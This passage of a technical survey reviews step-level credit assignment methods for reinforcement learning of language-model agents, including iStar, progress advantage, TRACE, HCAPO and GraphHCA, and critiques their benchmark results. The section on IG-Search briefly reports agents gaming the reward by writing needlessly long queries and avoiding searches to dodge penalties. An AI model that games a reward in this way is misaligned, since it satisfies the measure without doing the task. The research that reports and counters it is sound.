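Here + marks the successful attempt, − marks the failed one, and σ turns the difference between their total scores into a probability. If the step scores add up to 0.4 for the successful attempt and −0.2 for the failed one, the PRM's estimated probability that the successful attempt is better is σ(0.6), or 65%. Training raises this probability. The totals exclude text from the environment.

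Suppose the agent selects size large in many failed shopping attempts and medium in successful ones. The PRM can most easily separate the two groups by making "large" less probable and "medium" more probable. Both groups include searching for the shirt, so that step's score changes little. Like both AgentPRMs, this PRM can generalize across similar pages.

Liu and colleagues prove that a PRM with the lowest possible loss defines a reward for each step. In practice, the PRM receives a limited update in each iteration while π_old keeps changing, so the scores only approximate that reward. Experiments are therefore the main way to judge whether the scores are useful.

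iStar removes the cost of step labels and extra rollouts. It still has to store and update a second model, usually as large as the policy, much as PPO does with its critic. The probabilities under π_old add little cost because the clipped update already needs them. Liu and colleagues say the extra computing is small compared with running the agent, and they suggest merging the two models in future work to save memory.

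### What iStar adds to training

The main comparison used 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and three training runs per method. VisualSokoban is Sokoban with the puzzle shown to the agent as images. RLOO takes its baseline from the other attempts at the task.

| Method | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | not tested |
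| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

iStar added 9.1 points to RLOO on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban. Its lead of 2.4 points over GiGPO on WebShop could be chance, because results varied by 3.9 points between GiGPO's runs and 2.8 between iStar's. The lead of 5.8 points on VisualSokoban is more convincing. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best validation result from each run.

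The iStar paper also reports tests on SOTOPIA, where two language models play characters with private goals and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well each achieves its goal. GiGPO is a poor fit for this task because conversations rarely pass through identical states. On the harder scenarios, iStar raised the score of a Llama model trained with GRPO from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, not the 14% and 48% stated in the paper. The larger gain is well beyond the variation between runs.

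In single runs on WebShop, RLOO reached 76.6%, iStar with token-level scores reached 82.0%, and the full method reached 89.1%. This supports scoring whole steps, but the full method's run was well above its three-run average of 86.5%. Adding the step scores to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%. Liu and colleagues recommend computing advantages separately for the step scores and the outcome reward, then adding them.

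iStar's results also depended heavily on the weight given to the step scores. WebShop success was 89.1% with a weight of 1, but 79.7% with a weight of 0.5 and 78.1% with a weight of 2. A developer who applies iStar to a new task will therefore probably need some training runs to find a good weight.

### Progress advantage and random environments

Progress advantage, which Changdae Oh and colleagues introduced in June 2026 in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, scores steps without training a PRM. It compares a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning with an earlier checkpoint, such as Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Both models process a finished attempt, and each token's score is the difference between its log probabilities under the two. The score omits β, which is the same for every token and so does not affect the ranking.

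Earlier work on implicit rewards treated the total score as a measure of the total reward. That is correct if the next state is always the same for a given action. Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, adding up the scores gives

Σₜ β log(π*(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) = R − V(s₀) − Σₜ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)])

The last sum measures luck, or how much better each new state was than the average result of the same action. In a deterministic environment this sum is zero, and V(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a task, so the total score ranks attempts by their reward. In a random environment, the total score leaves out luck, so it no longer matches the reward.

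The score of a single action is still an advantage, because the derivation treats each state separately and Q(s,a) already averages over the environment's possible responses. When a search happens to return an unusually good page, AgentPRM (Xi et al.) credits the agent's next action with the improvement. The probability ratio does not give the action this credit, because the probabilities of all actions on that page must add up to 1, so training cannot make them all more probable.

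This is useful for crediting steps in training, but less useful for choosing among finished attempts, where a lucky success is as good as any other. Oh and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on two kinds of puzzle and using the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles. On Sokoban, which has no randomness, this method picked a successful attempt every time. On FrozenLake, where a move goes in the intended direction only 80% of the time, it did better than random choice but far worse than the best possible result.

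### Tests with published models

For best-of-8 selection, Oh and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each task and kept the attempt with the highest score. The table shows the average success rate across four benchmarks: BFCLv4 (tool calls), WebShop, AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) and the airline part of τ²-bench (customer service). Self-Certainty and DeepConf measure how confident the model was in its own text. WildReward-8B is a reward model trained on conversations between users and chatbots, and ThinkPRM-14B is a PRM trained on mathematics.

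| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average attempt) | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Self-Certainty | 29.0% | 51.5% |
| DeepConf, better of two versions | 31.4% | 55.8% |
| WildReward-8B | 33.1% | 54.8% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Progress advantage achieved about half of the possible improvement over random choice, while the other scorers achieved almost none. Its gains come mainly from WebShop and the airline tasks. On AgentDojo, a single attempt in which the model always chose its most probable token did better than progress advantage, scoring 48.5% against 43.3% for Gemma4-4B and 94.8% against 91.8% for Qwen3.5-9B.

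WildReward and ThinkPRM are weak baselines because neither was trained on agent tasks. AgentPRM (Xi et al.) is a fairer comparison, and Oh and colleagues trained their own copy of it for WebShop. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, AgentPRM reached 33%, compared with 35% for both progress advantage and ThinkPRM-14B and 31% for an average attempt. The two-point gap between AgentPRM and progress advantage is only two of 100 tasks, so it doesn't show that progress advantage is better. But the result suggests that a score that requires no extra training can do about as well as a PRM trained for the task.

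The next test was to predict whether an attempt had succeeded. The table shows the chance, averaged over four agent models, that a scorer ranks a successful attempt above a failed one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Scorer | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Certainty | 0.658 | 0.441 |
| DeepConf, bottom 10% of steps | 0.669 | 0.446 |
| WildReward-8B | 0.420 | 0.596 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 0.520 | 0.591 |
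| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge | 0.644 | 0.818 |
| Progress advantage | 0.781 | 0.671 |

There are only 50 airline tasks, and one agent solved just six. The 95% interval for progress advantage with that agent runs from 0.44 to 0.96, and Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general. Each agent made only one attempt per task, so a scorer could do well by recognizing difficult tasks, a problem that also affected probes on coding agents. Best-of-8 selection avoids this because it compares attempts at the same task.

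The most relevant test for crediting steps is finding the decisive error in a failed attempt. Oh and colleagues used 184 failures by teams of agents from the Who&When benchmark and predicted that the lowest-scoring step was the error. On the part of the benchmark with a hand-designed agent team, progress advantage came close to AgenTracer, a model trained on 2,500 failures with labelled errors. This is encouraging, but finding the worst step is easier than valuing every step accurately, and none of the experiments used progress advantage to train an agent. A policy's own ratio could not replace the outcome reward in training, because maximizing it would push the policy further from the reference.

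### How much the choice of rule matters

Scoring an attempt requires a rule for combining token scores into step scores, and step scores into a score for the whole attempt. Oh and colleagues tried 25 such rules, such as averaging the tokens and then taking the lowest step, and reported the best one for each model and benchmark. Choosing the best of 25 results can produce gains by chance. On the airline tasks, Gemma4-4B succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 29 of the 50 tasks. If 25 unrelated rules chose among those attempts at random, the best rule could be expected to beat the average by as much as 10 points. The reported gain is 13.5 points. The real rules are related, so the effect of chance should be smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the gain.

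Results are more realistic with one fixed rule for each type of test. Progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods at choosing attempts, although its average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44. At predicting success it ranked second, with an average rank of 3.75, only slightly ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 4.12. These results are still somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the fixed rules using the same data. The paper is also inconsistent about the rule for choosing attempts. The text gives the mean over tokens and the maximum over steps, while the results table gives the last token and the last step.

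It is also unclear how much the comparison between two models contributes. With the best rule for each setting, the ratio averaged 0.732 at predicting success, compared with 0.679 for the trained model's probabilities alone and 0.695 for the reference model's alone. The reference model alone therefore provided most of the signal. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that they could score mathematics solutions without the reference model and lose little or no accuracy.

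### Where the proof and practice differ

The proof assumes that training has found the best possible policy for a reward with a penalty. Real training stops before that point, and the trained policy may have habits that raised the reward without helping the user. A high score then means that training made an action more probable, whether or not the action was useful. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check the assumption, because developers rarely publish their full training settings.

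Many developers also train without the penalty and rely on clipping, which compares the policy with the version that made the latest batch of attempts, not with the original reference. The policy can therefore move far from the reference over many updates. With a clipping range of ε = 0.2, ten updates that each raise an action's probability by 20% multiply it by about 6. Oh and colleagues argue that leaving out the penalty makes little difference because clipping keeps the policy close to the reference, but their proof assumes that the ratio of the trained policy to the reference stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Even staying that close would not be enough, because the derivation needs the exact form of the best policy under the penalty. Liu and colleagues leave out the penalty in iStar because an agent may need to move far from its original behaviour to succeed. This doesn't undermine iStar's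 scores, which come from a separately trained PRM.

The right reference can be hard to obtain. For three of the four model families in the main tests, Oh and colleagues used the base model without instruction training, so the ratio also reflects what the model learned from example conversations, such as how to format a reply. They suggest using a reference that differs enough from the trained model to give a useful signal, but not so much that it adds unrelated differences.

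The Sokoban experiment, where the researchers knew the true reference, shows how much the choice of reference can matter. With the true reference, the score always found a successful attempt. With the base model instead, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points. No method yet reliably replaces a missing reference. Averaging the weights of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference in Sokoban, but it mostly made predictions worse on the airline tasks. There, a more elaborate merging method called TIES improved predictions over a wide range of settings.

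These problems are smallest for a developer who trains the agent and keeps the starting checkpoint. In the WebShop test, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further with GRPO and compared it with its checkpoint from just before that training. Using this pair raised best-of-8 success from 35% to 38%, again a small difference on 100 tasks. An outside user needs both sets of weights and enough memory to run them, about 36 GB for a pair of 9-billion-parameter models. Proprietary agents therefore can't supply the scores, but a pair of open-weight models can score another model's attempts. When Gemma4-4B and its base model were used to score Qwen3.5-9B's attempts at the airline tasks, progress advantage reached 0.754 at predicting success, slightly higher than the 0.720 it reached with Qwen3.5-9B's own checkpoints.

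## TRACE and hindsight methods: judging steps with the answer in hand

A trainer often knows things the agent doesn't, such as the correct answer to a research question or how an attempt ended. TRACE uses the correct answer, crediting a step if it makes that answer easier to predict. Hindsight methods such as HCAPO and GraphHCA use the outcome, crediting an action if it looks more probable once the attempt is known to have succeeded. TRACE clearly improves results on long searches, but only for questions with short answers. GraphHCA has the strongest results among the hindsight methods, and its calculation amounts to estimating state values.

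### How TRACE values a state

In July 2026, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents, opening pages and finding text in them. Each update goes through these steps:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a question, each with up to 60 tool calls.
2. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the initial policy reads the attempt so far. It writes nothing. The trainer only looks up the probability it assigns to each token of the correct answer y*, and averages the logarithms: ℓₖ = (1/|y*|) Σⱼ log π_ref(y*ⱼ | Sₖ, earlier answer tokens).
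3. The remaining gap is dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1, and the state value is V(Sₖ) = log(d₀/dₖ).
4. The change in value from a tool call is δₖ = V(Sₖ₊₁) − V(Sₖ) = log(dₖ/dₖ₊₁).
5. Each call's credit is a weighted average of its own change and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The last three calls also get a share of the attempt's GRPO score.
6. The trainer multiplies this credit by 0.2 and adds it to the GRPO score.

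The log-ratio rewards the fraction of the gap that a step closes. Halving the gap always earns log 2, or 0.69. Without the ratio, reducing the gap from 5.1 to 5.0 would earn as much as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1.

Suppose an agent has to find the former name of a software company. Its first search identifies the company, its second repeats the first, and its third finds a page with the former name.

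| State | Average log-probability | Gap d | Change in value | Credit with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −3.9 | 4.0 | | |
| After search 1 | −1.9 | 2.0 | +0.69 | +0.89 |
| After search 2 | −1.9 | 2.0 | 0 | +1.02 |
| After search 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | +2.30 | +2.30 |

The changes in value add up to log(4.0/0.2) = 3.0 however many searches the agent makes, so repeating a search adds nothing to the total. Looking ahead weakens this protection. It is meant to give a search some credit when it lists a link that the agent opens a step later. Here it gives the useless second search more credit than the useful first one, because the second comes just before the decisive step. Dropping the second search would lower the total credit from 4.2 to 3.7. Tao and colleagues accept this as a tradeoff for crediting delayed effects.

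If all eight attempts fail, GRPO, GiGPO and RewardFlow provide no training signal, but TRACE still gives the three searches credits of +0.18, +0.20 and +0.46. If this attempt fails while others succeed, the credit may be too small to offset the penalty on a good step. With a GRPO score of −1, the third search ends up at −0.86 and the other two at about −1.04, so training still discourages the decisive third search, only slightly less.

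### Results on long searches

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions that require at least two documents. They tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus, which has hard research questions and a fixed set of documents, and on three benchmarks that use the open web. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes the probability ratio for a whole response instead of for each token.

| Accuracy | Before training | GRPO | GSPO | GiGPO | TRACE |
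|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 4 billion parameters | 7.2% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 27.7% | 35.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 30 billion | 8.4% | 36.4% | 39.7% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Average of four benchmarks, 4 billion | 13.4% | 29.5% | 28.2% | 26.5% | 34.0% |
| Average of four benchmarks, 30 billion | 16.7% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 29.7% | 38.1% |

TRACE has the highest score on all four benchmarks with both models, beating the best alternative by about five points on average. GiGPO does worse than GRPO, perhaps because search agents rarely reach the same state. With TRACE, the larger model was more accurate after 160 updates than the outcome-only baseline was after 200. But TongyiDS, an agent of the same size with a different training process, averages 58.4%, so better credit is only a small part of what makes a research agent strong.

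Single runs with the smaller model on BrowseComp-Plus suggest that the exact formula matters. Crediting the raw change in log-probability gave 32.4%, and crediting the log-ratio gave 35.5%. The longest look-ahead tested gave 28.9%, below GRPO. The weight of the credit matters too, but the paper is unclear about its size. The set-up gives 0.2, while the experiment that varies it starts at 1 and has its best result at 3.

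Tao and colleagues do not report how much time TRACE adds. Scoring an attempt's states takes one batched pass through the frozen model, which should be much faster than generating the attempt. However, the frozen model takes extra storage, because these runs had no penalty for drifting from a reference policy and so would not otherwise have needed a frozen model. Tao and colleagues ran it on a separate server.

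*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method and does report its effect on training time. It compares the answer's log-probability given the retrieved documents with its average log-probability given random documents from other questions. The current policy computes these probabilities, so the method needs no second model, and training takes about 6.4% longer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 43.0%, only 0.9 points above GiGPO. These questions take far fewer searches than TRACE's, so there are fewer steps to divide credit among.

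### What the likelihood of an answer can miss

TRACE needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for a coding agent that has to change several files, or for an assistant whose tasks have no single correct response. A correct program can take many forms, and a good step may not make one particular version more likely. Even a short answer can have several valid wordings, so Liang and colleagues average over the wordings they know.

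A page can also make the answer more probable just by containing the answer's words. One of TRACE's training questions is which of two airlines won recognition as an employer. The first search listed the right airline's careers page and earned +6.39, nearly all of the credit in the attempt. Opening that page settled the question but earned +0.59. The search's high score is reasonable if the agent then checks the page, but a list that mentioned the airline for some other reason might have scored well too.

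Answers that are easy to guess raise a related problem. Tao and colleagues present five failed attempts in which the agent supposedly had enough information to answer but then went wrong. In one, it searched an incomplete page for a surname, found no match, and concluded that none of three women had that name. The correct answer was two, and TRACE sensibly gave the search a score of −4.05. But in four of the five examples the correct answer is 1 or 2, which a model may rate as probable before it has found any evidence.

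The paper does not test either problem directly. The outcome reward limits the damage, since an agent that collects names without working out the answer still fails. Subtracting what the model could have guessed anyway might also help. *Dr. Free* (2026), a method for generating practice questions for search agents, does this. Its score is the answer's likelihood given the full evidence minus the answer's highest likelihood given any of several shortcuts, such as the question alone.

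Liang and colleagues found that agents can exploit this kind of reward in other ways. The model wrote needlessly long queries when every token of a query received the full bonus, and it could stop searching when bad searches received the full penalty. They therefore divide the bonus by the length of the query and multiply penalties by 0.1. They also ignore scores between −0.5 and +0.5, because even a good search can slightly lower the model's confidence when it can already answer the question.

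It is less clear whether a frozen model becomes a poor judge as the policy improves. When Tao and colleagues replaced the initial model with a checkpoint taken after 200 updates, accuracy was 36.1% instead of 35.6%. The initial model seems good enough, probably because recognizing an answer in a transcript is much easier than finding it. But this was one comparison with a small model, and a much stronger policy might collect indirect evidence that its initial version cannot interpret.

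In a separate check on 830 attempts, an attempt's total credit correlated with success at 0.71. This is encouraging, but some of the correlation may reflect easy questions rather than good steps, a problem that also affected probes on coding agents.

An agent can also identify its own useful steps. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent summarizes its work and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. The trainer gives more weight to a cited turn if successful attempts cite similar turns and failed ones do not. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method reached 40.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 27.7% for GRPO and 32.5% when random turns replaced the agent's citations. The test had only 83 questions, and the agents trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so the scores are not comparable with TRACE's. The method still needs a way to check final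 answers, but it does not have to score the probability of one exact wording.

### Comparing probabilities before and after the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares how often the policy takes an action with how often it took that action in successful attempts. It compares a single policy's behavior with and without the outcome taken into account, whereas iStar compares two models in the same situation.

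Bayes' rule shows what the comparison measures. If h(a|s) is the probability of action a among the attempts that pass through state s and succeed, then

h(a|s) = π(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s)

and therefore

h(a|s) / π(a|s) = Q(s,a) / V(s)

On the T-shirt page, which has a value of 0.7, the agent selects medium 75% of the time and then succeeds with probability 0.9. Among successful attempts, the share that selected medium is 0.75 × 0.9 / 0.7, or 96%. Dividing that share by the original 75% gives a ratio of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29. For large, the ratio is 0.1/0.7 = 0.14. Subtracting 1 from each ratio and multiplying by 0.7 gives the advantages, +0.2 for medium and −0.6 for large.

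The ratio thus contains the same information as the action value, and estimating it is no easier in principle. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that estimating h accurately for a language model would require either extra rollouts from the same point or another trained model. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses estimates of the ratio to choose where to restart an agent. A low ratio marks a decision that made success less likely, so the trainer returns to the state before that decision and samples alternatives.

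### HCAPO: asking the agent in retrospect

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid training another model by putting the outcome in the prompt. Their method, HCAPO, shows the agent the final state of an attempt and computes how probable the agent now finds each action it took. The score p(aₜ) is the average probability per token, softened so that extreme values count less. HCAPO then computes

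ρₜ = p(aₜ) / (average p in the attempt), limited to between 0.8 and 1.2

Qₜ = ρₜ · 0.95^(T−t) · R

It standardizes these values within the group of attempts and adds them to the GRPO score. In successful attempts, it replaces negative step-level scores with zero.

HCAPO's ratio differs from the one in the theory. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that HCAPO divides by the average score of the other actions in the attempt and never computes the action's probability without knowledge of the outcome. For example, pressing "Buy" after selecting the right size might have a probability of 99% with or without that knowledge. The true ratio is then 1, but HCAPO gives the action extra credit if the rest of the attempt was less predictable.

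The hindsight score also has limited influence, changing an action's value by at most a factor of 1.5, while the discount reduces the value of a step 20 turns before the end to 36% of its undiscounted value. The discount also favours short successful attempts over long ones. On WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 steps per attempt, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues credit hindsight with removing redundant actions, but the discount alone would also tend to shorten attempts. They have no run with ρ fixed at 1 to separate the two effects.

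HCAPO clearly beats GRPO, whatever the reason. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it scored 87.0% on ALFWorld and 68.5% on WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 91.4% and 73.8%. These scores are 8 to 14 points above GRPO's published results and within about 1.5 points of the better version of GiGPO. On search questions, HCAPO led GiGPO by 2.2 points with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 1.1 points with the 7-billion one. Averaging each action's value with that of the next action raised the 7-billion model's ALFWorld score to 96.9%, but barely helped the 1.5-billion model. Computing the hindsight scores took 8.3% of training time.

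Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may be poor judges of their own actions, and that a prompt containing the outcome is unlike anything the agent normally sees. RELACE has the same weakness, but it scores each action with and without the outcome and takes the ratio of the two scores. It also compares actions taken from the same state, as GiGPO does. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 96.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop. Its lead over HCAPO's published scores reflects both changes, so we can't tell how much the corrected ratio helps.

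### GraphHCA: computing the ratio from a graph

If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, Q(s,a) is the value of the next state, s′, and the hindsight ratio is V(s′)/V(s). *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to avoid hindsight prompts. It merges the attempts at a task into a graph of states, as RewardFlow does. It then estimates each state's value, with a discount of 0.95, using the same rule as *Back to the Definition* (Yao and colleagues), which weights each action by how often the agent took it.

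The credit for an action is log V(s′) − log V(s), with any V below 0.01 raised to 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. The trainer standardizes this credit among actions from the same state and adds it to the GRPO score.

The logarithm keeps the actions in the same order but changes the distances between them. A fall from 0.1 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1, so differences between poor states matter more.

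The table shows success rates from the GraphHCA paper. GraphGPO, by Cheng, He and colleagues, credits actions by shortest distance to success.

| Environment and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO | GraphGPO | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 71.1% | 89.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 73.4% | 93.8% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 64.1% | 74.2% | 68.5% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
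| WebShop, 7 billion | 75.4% | 82.0% | 73.8% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 71.1% | 79.0% | not tested | 81.6% | 84.0% |

GraphHCA's lead is clearest on ALFWorld with the smaller model. On WebShop, it is level with GraphGPO. The comparison with HCAPO is unreliable because HCAPO's scores match those Tan and colleagues published, while GRPO scores 7 to 9 points higher on WebShop here than in their paper. The table also leaves out HCAPO's best ALFWorld result, 96.9%, which equals GraphHCA's.

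The most useful experiment tests whether a state's value should reflect the average outcome or the best one. GraphHCA uses the average, unlike RewardFlow and GraphGPO. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average with the maximum and changed nothing else, ALFWorld success fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%. These figures are averages over three training runs, so they are good evidence for weighting outcomes by how often they occur, at least on ALFWorld. Training with GraphHCA's step-level score but without the GRPO score still reached 92.5%, whereas training with RewardFlow's step-level score alone failed.

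GraphHCA also takes much less computation than HCAPO. Building the graph and computing the credit took 0.14 seconds per iteration, or 0.06% of the iteration's total time. But GraphHCA needs states that a program can match, and its formula does not hold exactly if the environment is random or if the chance of success depends on earlier steps that the state leaves out.

HCAPO, RELACE and GraphHCA, like RewardFlow, give no step-level credit if every attempt fails. TRACE can still give it, because it takes the correct answer from the training data, so the agent doesn't have to find it first.

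## Generative critics and general-purpose judges

A developer can spend more on a better critic instead of looking for a cheap substitute, or use a judge that someone else has already trained. Critics that reason in text, or that read other attempts at the same problem, predict values much more accurately than ordinary critics, but researchers have so far tested them only on mathematics. A general-purpose judge with no training on the task raised GRPO's success rate by 13 to 29 points on ALFWorld and WebShop, for less than $20 per training run. On computer tasks recorded as screenshots, giving each step its own score did not consistently improve results.

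### What a critic costs

PPO's critic is usually as large as the policy. Training a network typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Training a policy and a critic with P parameters each therefore takes about 32P bytes, or 128 GB if both have 4 billion parameters. A frozen critic needs only its weights, which lowers the total to about 18P bytes. In *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), runs with a 4-billion-parameter model used 19% fewer GPU-hours with a frozen critic than with one trained throughout. Removing the critic, as GRPO does, saves close to half of a run's memory, according to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026).

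The critic also adds computation. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for each token a model reads or writes, and 6 for each token it trains on. GRPO generates each attempt, reads it again and trains on it, for a total of 10 operations per parameter per token. A critic of the same size also reads each attempt and trains on it, which adds 8, so PPO takes 1.8 times as much computation as GRPO for the same attempts.

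*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who switched to GRPO cited memory use, simpler software and the critic's unreliable predictions. Li and colleagues dispute part of this. Their PPO runs failed when they made between 2 and 16 updates on each batch of attempts, but ran stably for hundreds of steps with one update per batch. They conclude that the critic did not cause the failures.

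Like the probes on coding agents, their critic could identify difficult problems long before it could distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. After 256 tokens of a solution, it ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 96% of the time across all problems, but did little better than chance when both attempts were at the same problem. After 4,096 tokens, it ranked attempts at the same problem correctly 84% of the time.

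Whether a critic is worth its cost depends largely on the number of attempts in each update. More attempts average out the noise in an update, but not the systematic errors in a critic's predictions. Wei and colleagues estimate how closely an update from B attempts follows the ideal direction (1 is a perfect match) as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the match with unlimited attempts, and ν measures the noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 128 attempts, PPO scores 0.41 and GRPO scores 0.25. With 16,384 attempts, PPO scores 0.89 and GRPO scores 0.94.

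Experiments roughly followed this pattern. On mathematics, GRPO matched PPO once each update used 256 to 1,024 attempts, as long as PPO relied only moderately on its critic. On command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, PPO still did better at 512 attempts, and GRPO matched it only at 2,048, the largest number tested. The command-line results come from one training run per setting, but they suggest that critics are most useful for long tasks with few attempts.

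That makes PPO's poor results in the GiGPO paper harder to explain, because those experiments used only 128 attempts per update. One difference is that Wei and colleagues gave their critics information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution to a math problem.

### A critic that reasons before it answers

An ordinary critic reads a partial solution and outputs a number in one pass. Shan and colleagues argue that this is too little computation for some value functions. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values take many sequential steps to compute, while a transformer performs a fixed number of steps per pass. Writing out intermediate reasoning would remove this limit, but using a larger network would not. The proof concerns these constructed problems, so it does not show that the values of ordinary mathematics solutions are this hard to compute.

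The experiments give the diagnosis more support. Shan and colleagues trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten runs per size. Ordinary critics had similar errors at every size, and their accuracy varied sharply between runs. Critics that reasoned in text had smaller errors at every size and improved with size.

*Start Classifying* (2026) argues instead that a single number is adequate in principle, but the usual training loss fits it badly. Its proposed critic spreads its prediction over 101 possible values, and the trainer uses the average. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five sets of competition problems from 15.9% to 18.7%, without the critic writing out any reasoning. At least some of the ordinary critic's weakness therefore seems to come from how it learns. A developer could try this fix first, since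 it changes only the critic's output layer and loss.

Shan and colleagues' method, GenAC, works as follows:

1. The trainer splits each solution into segments of about 120 tokens.
2. Before each segment, the critic reads the problem and the solution so far. It also receives the policy's size and recent average success rate.
3. The critic writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, then a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the predicted value, V̂.
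4. Every token in the segment gets the advantage R − V̂, which the trainer then standardizes across the batch.
5. The critic also learns by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 − (R − V̂)² for each prediction.

The fourth step applies the "outcome minus value" rule, which penalizes good steps before a fatal mistake even when the critic is accurate.

The critic picked the best of eight possible next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. On AIME 2024 problems, which were harder than its training problems, its mean squared error was less than half the ordinary critic's.

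The effect on the policy is less certain. After training on 25,600 problems, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.9% accuracy on six benchmarks with GenAC, 50.9% with PPO and a pretrained ordinary critic, and 50.0% with GRPO. The PPO and GRPO figures are averages over three runs each, while GenAC had only one run. GenAC's lead over PPO comes from two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four, the two methods differed by no more than about half a point.

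GenAC takes 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. VinePPO, with four rollouts from each segment, would take 4.3 times as much as PPO. These figures are calculated rather than based on measured times. Most of GenAC's extra computation comes from evaluating a solution as many as 33 times. With five evaluations, GenAC would take 2.1 times as much computation as GRPO, but Shan and colleagues did not test how well a policy trains with so few.

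The overhead could be lower for agents, which take long turns and need only one evaluation per turn. For the software-engineering agent with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, 300 tokens of reasoning per turn would add about 19,000 tokens, or 15%. Counted the same way, the total would be about 1.9 times GRPO's, close to PPO's 1.8. This assumes that 300 tokens are enough to assess a much longer history, which nobody has tested.

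A strong language model cannot simply replace the trained critic. Given the same information about the policy, GPT-5 predicted the policy's chance of success with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for GenAC's 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 may correctly judge that a solution is on the right track, but the solution's value also depends on how often this particular policy makes mistakes from there.

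### A critic that reads other attempts

In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) supply that knowledge by showing the critic up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. These attempts show how the policy tends to continue and which approaches succeed. In the T-shirt example, such a critic could see that earlier attempts usually failed after selecting size large. GiGPO learns the same thing by matching identical pages, but this critic can also compare attempts that never reach the same state.

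The critic's input must not include the rest of the attempt it is evaluating. When Manvi and colleagues included that attempt and its reward, the critic copied the reward. Its predictions equalled the outcome at every token, so every advantage was zero. POISE takes its baseline from a separate response for a similar reason.

The critic's prediction loss on two sets of competition problems fell steadily with the number of attempts k, roughly in proportion to k^−0.16. Doubling the number of attempts therefore reduces the loss by about 10%, and going from one to 32 reduces it by about 43%. Other attempts also helped the critic more than the correct answer did, because the answer is enough to check a finished solution but contains no information about how the policy usually behaves.

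Manvi and colleagues took nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 attempts and ran eight rollouts from each point to estimate its true value.

| Part of the attempt | Squared error without other attempts | Squared error with other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The error falls by more than half in every part. However, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, and the ordinary critic did worse than that in the middle third, so the improvement there is partly due to a weak baseline.

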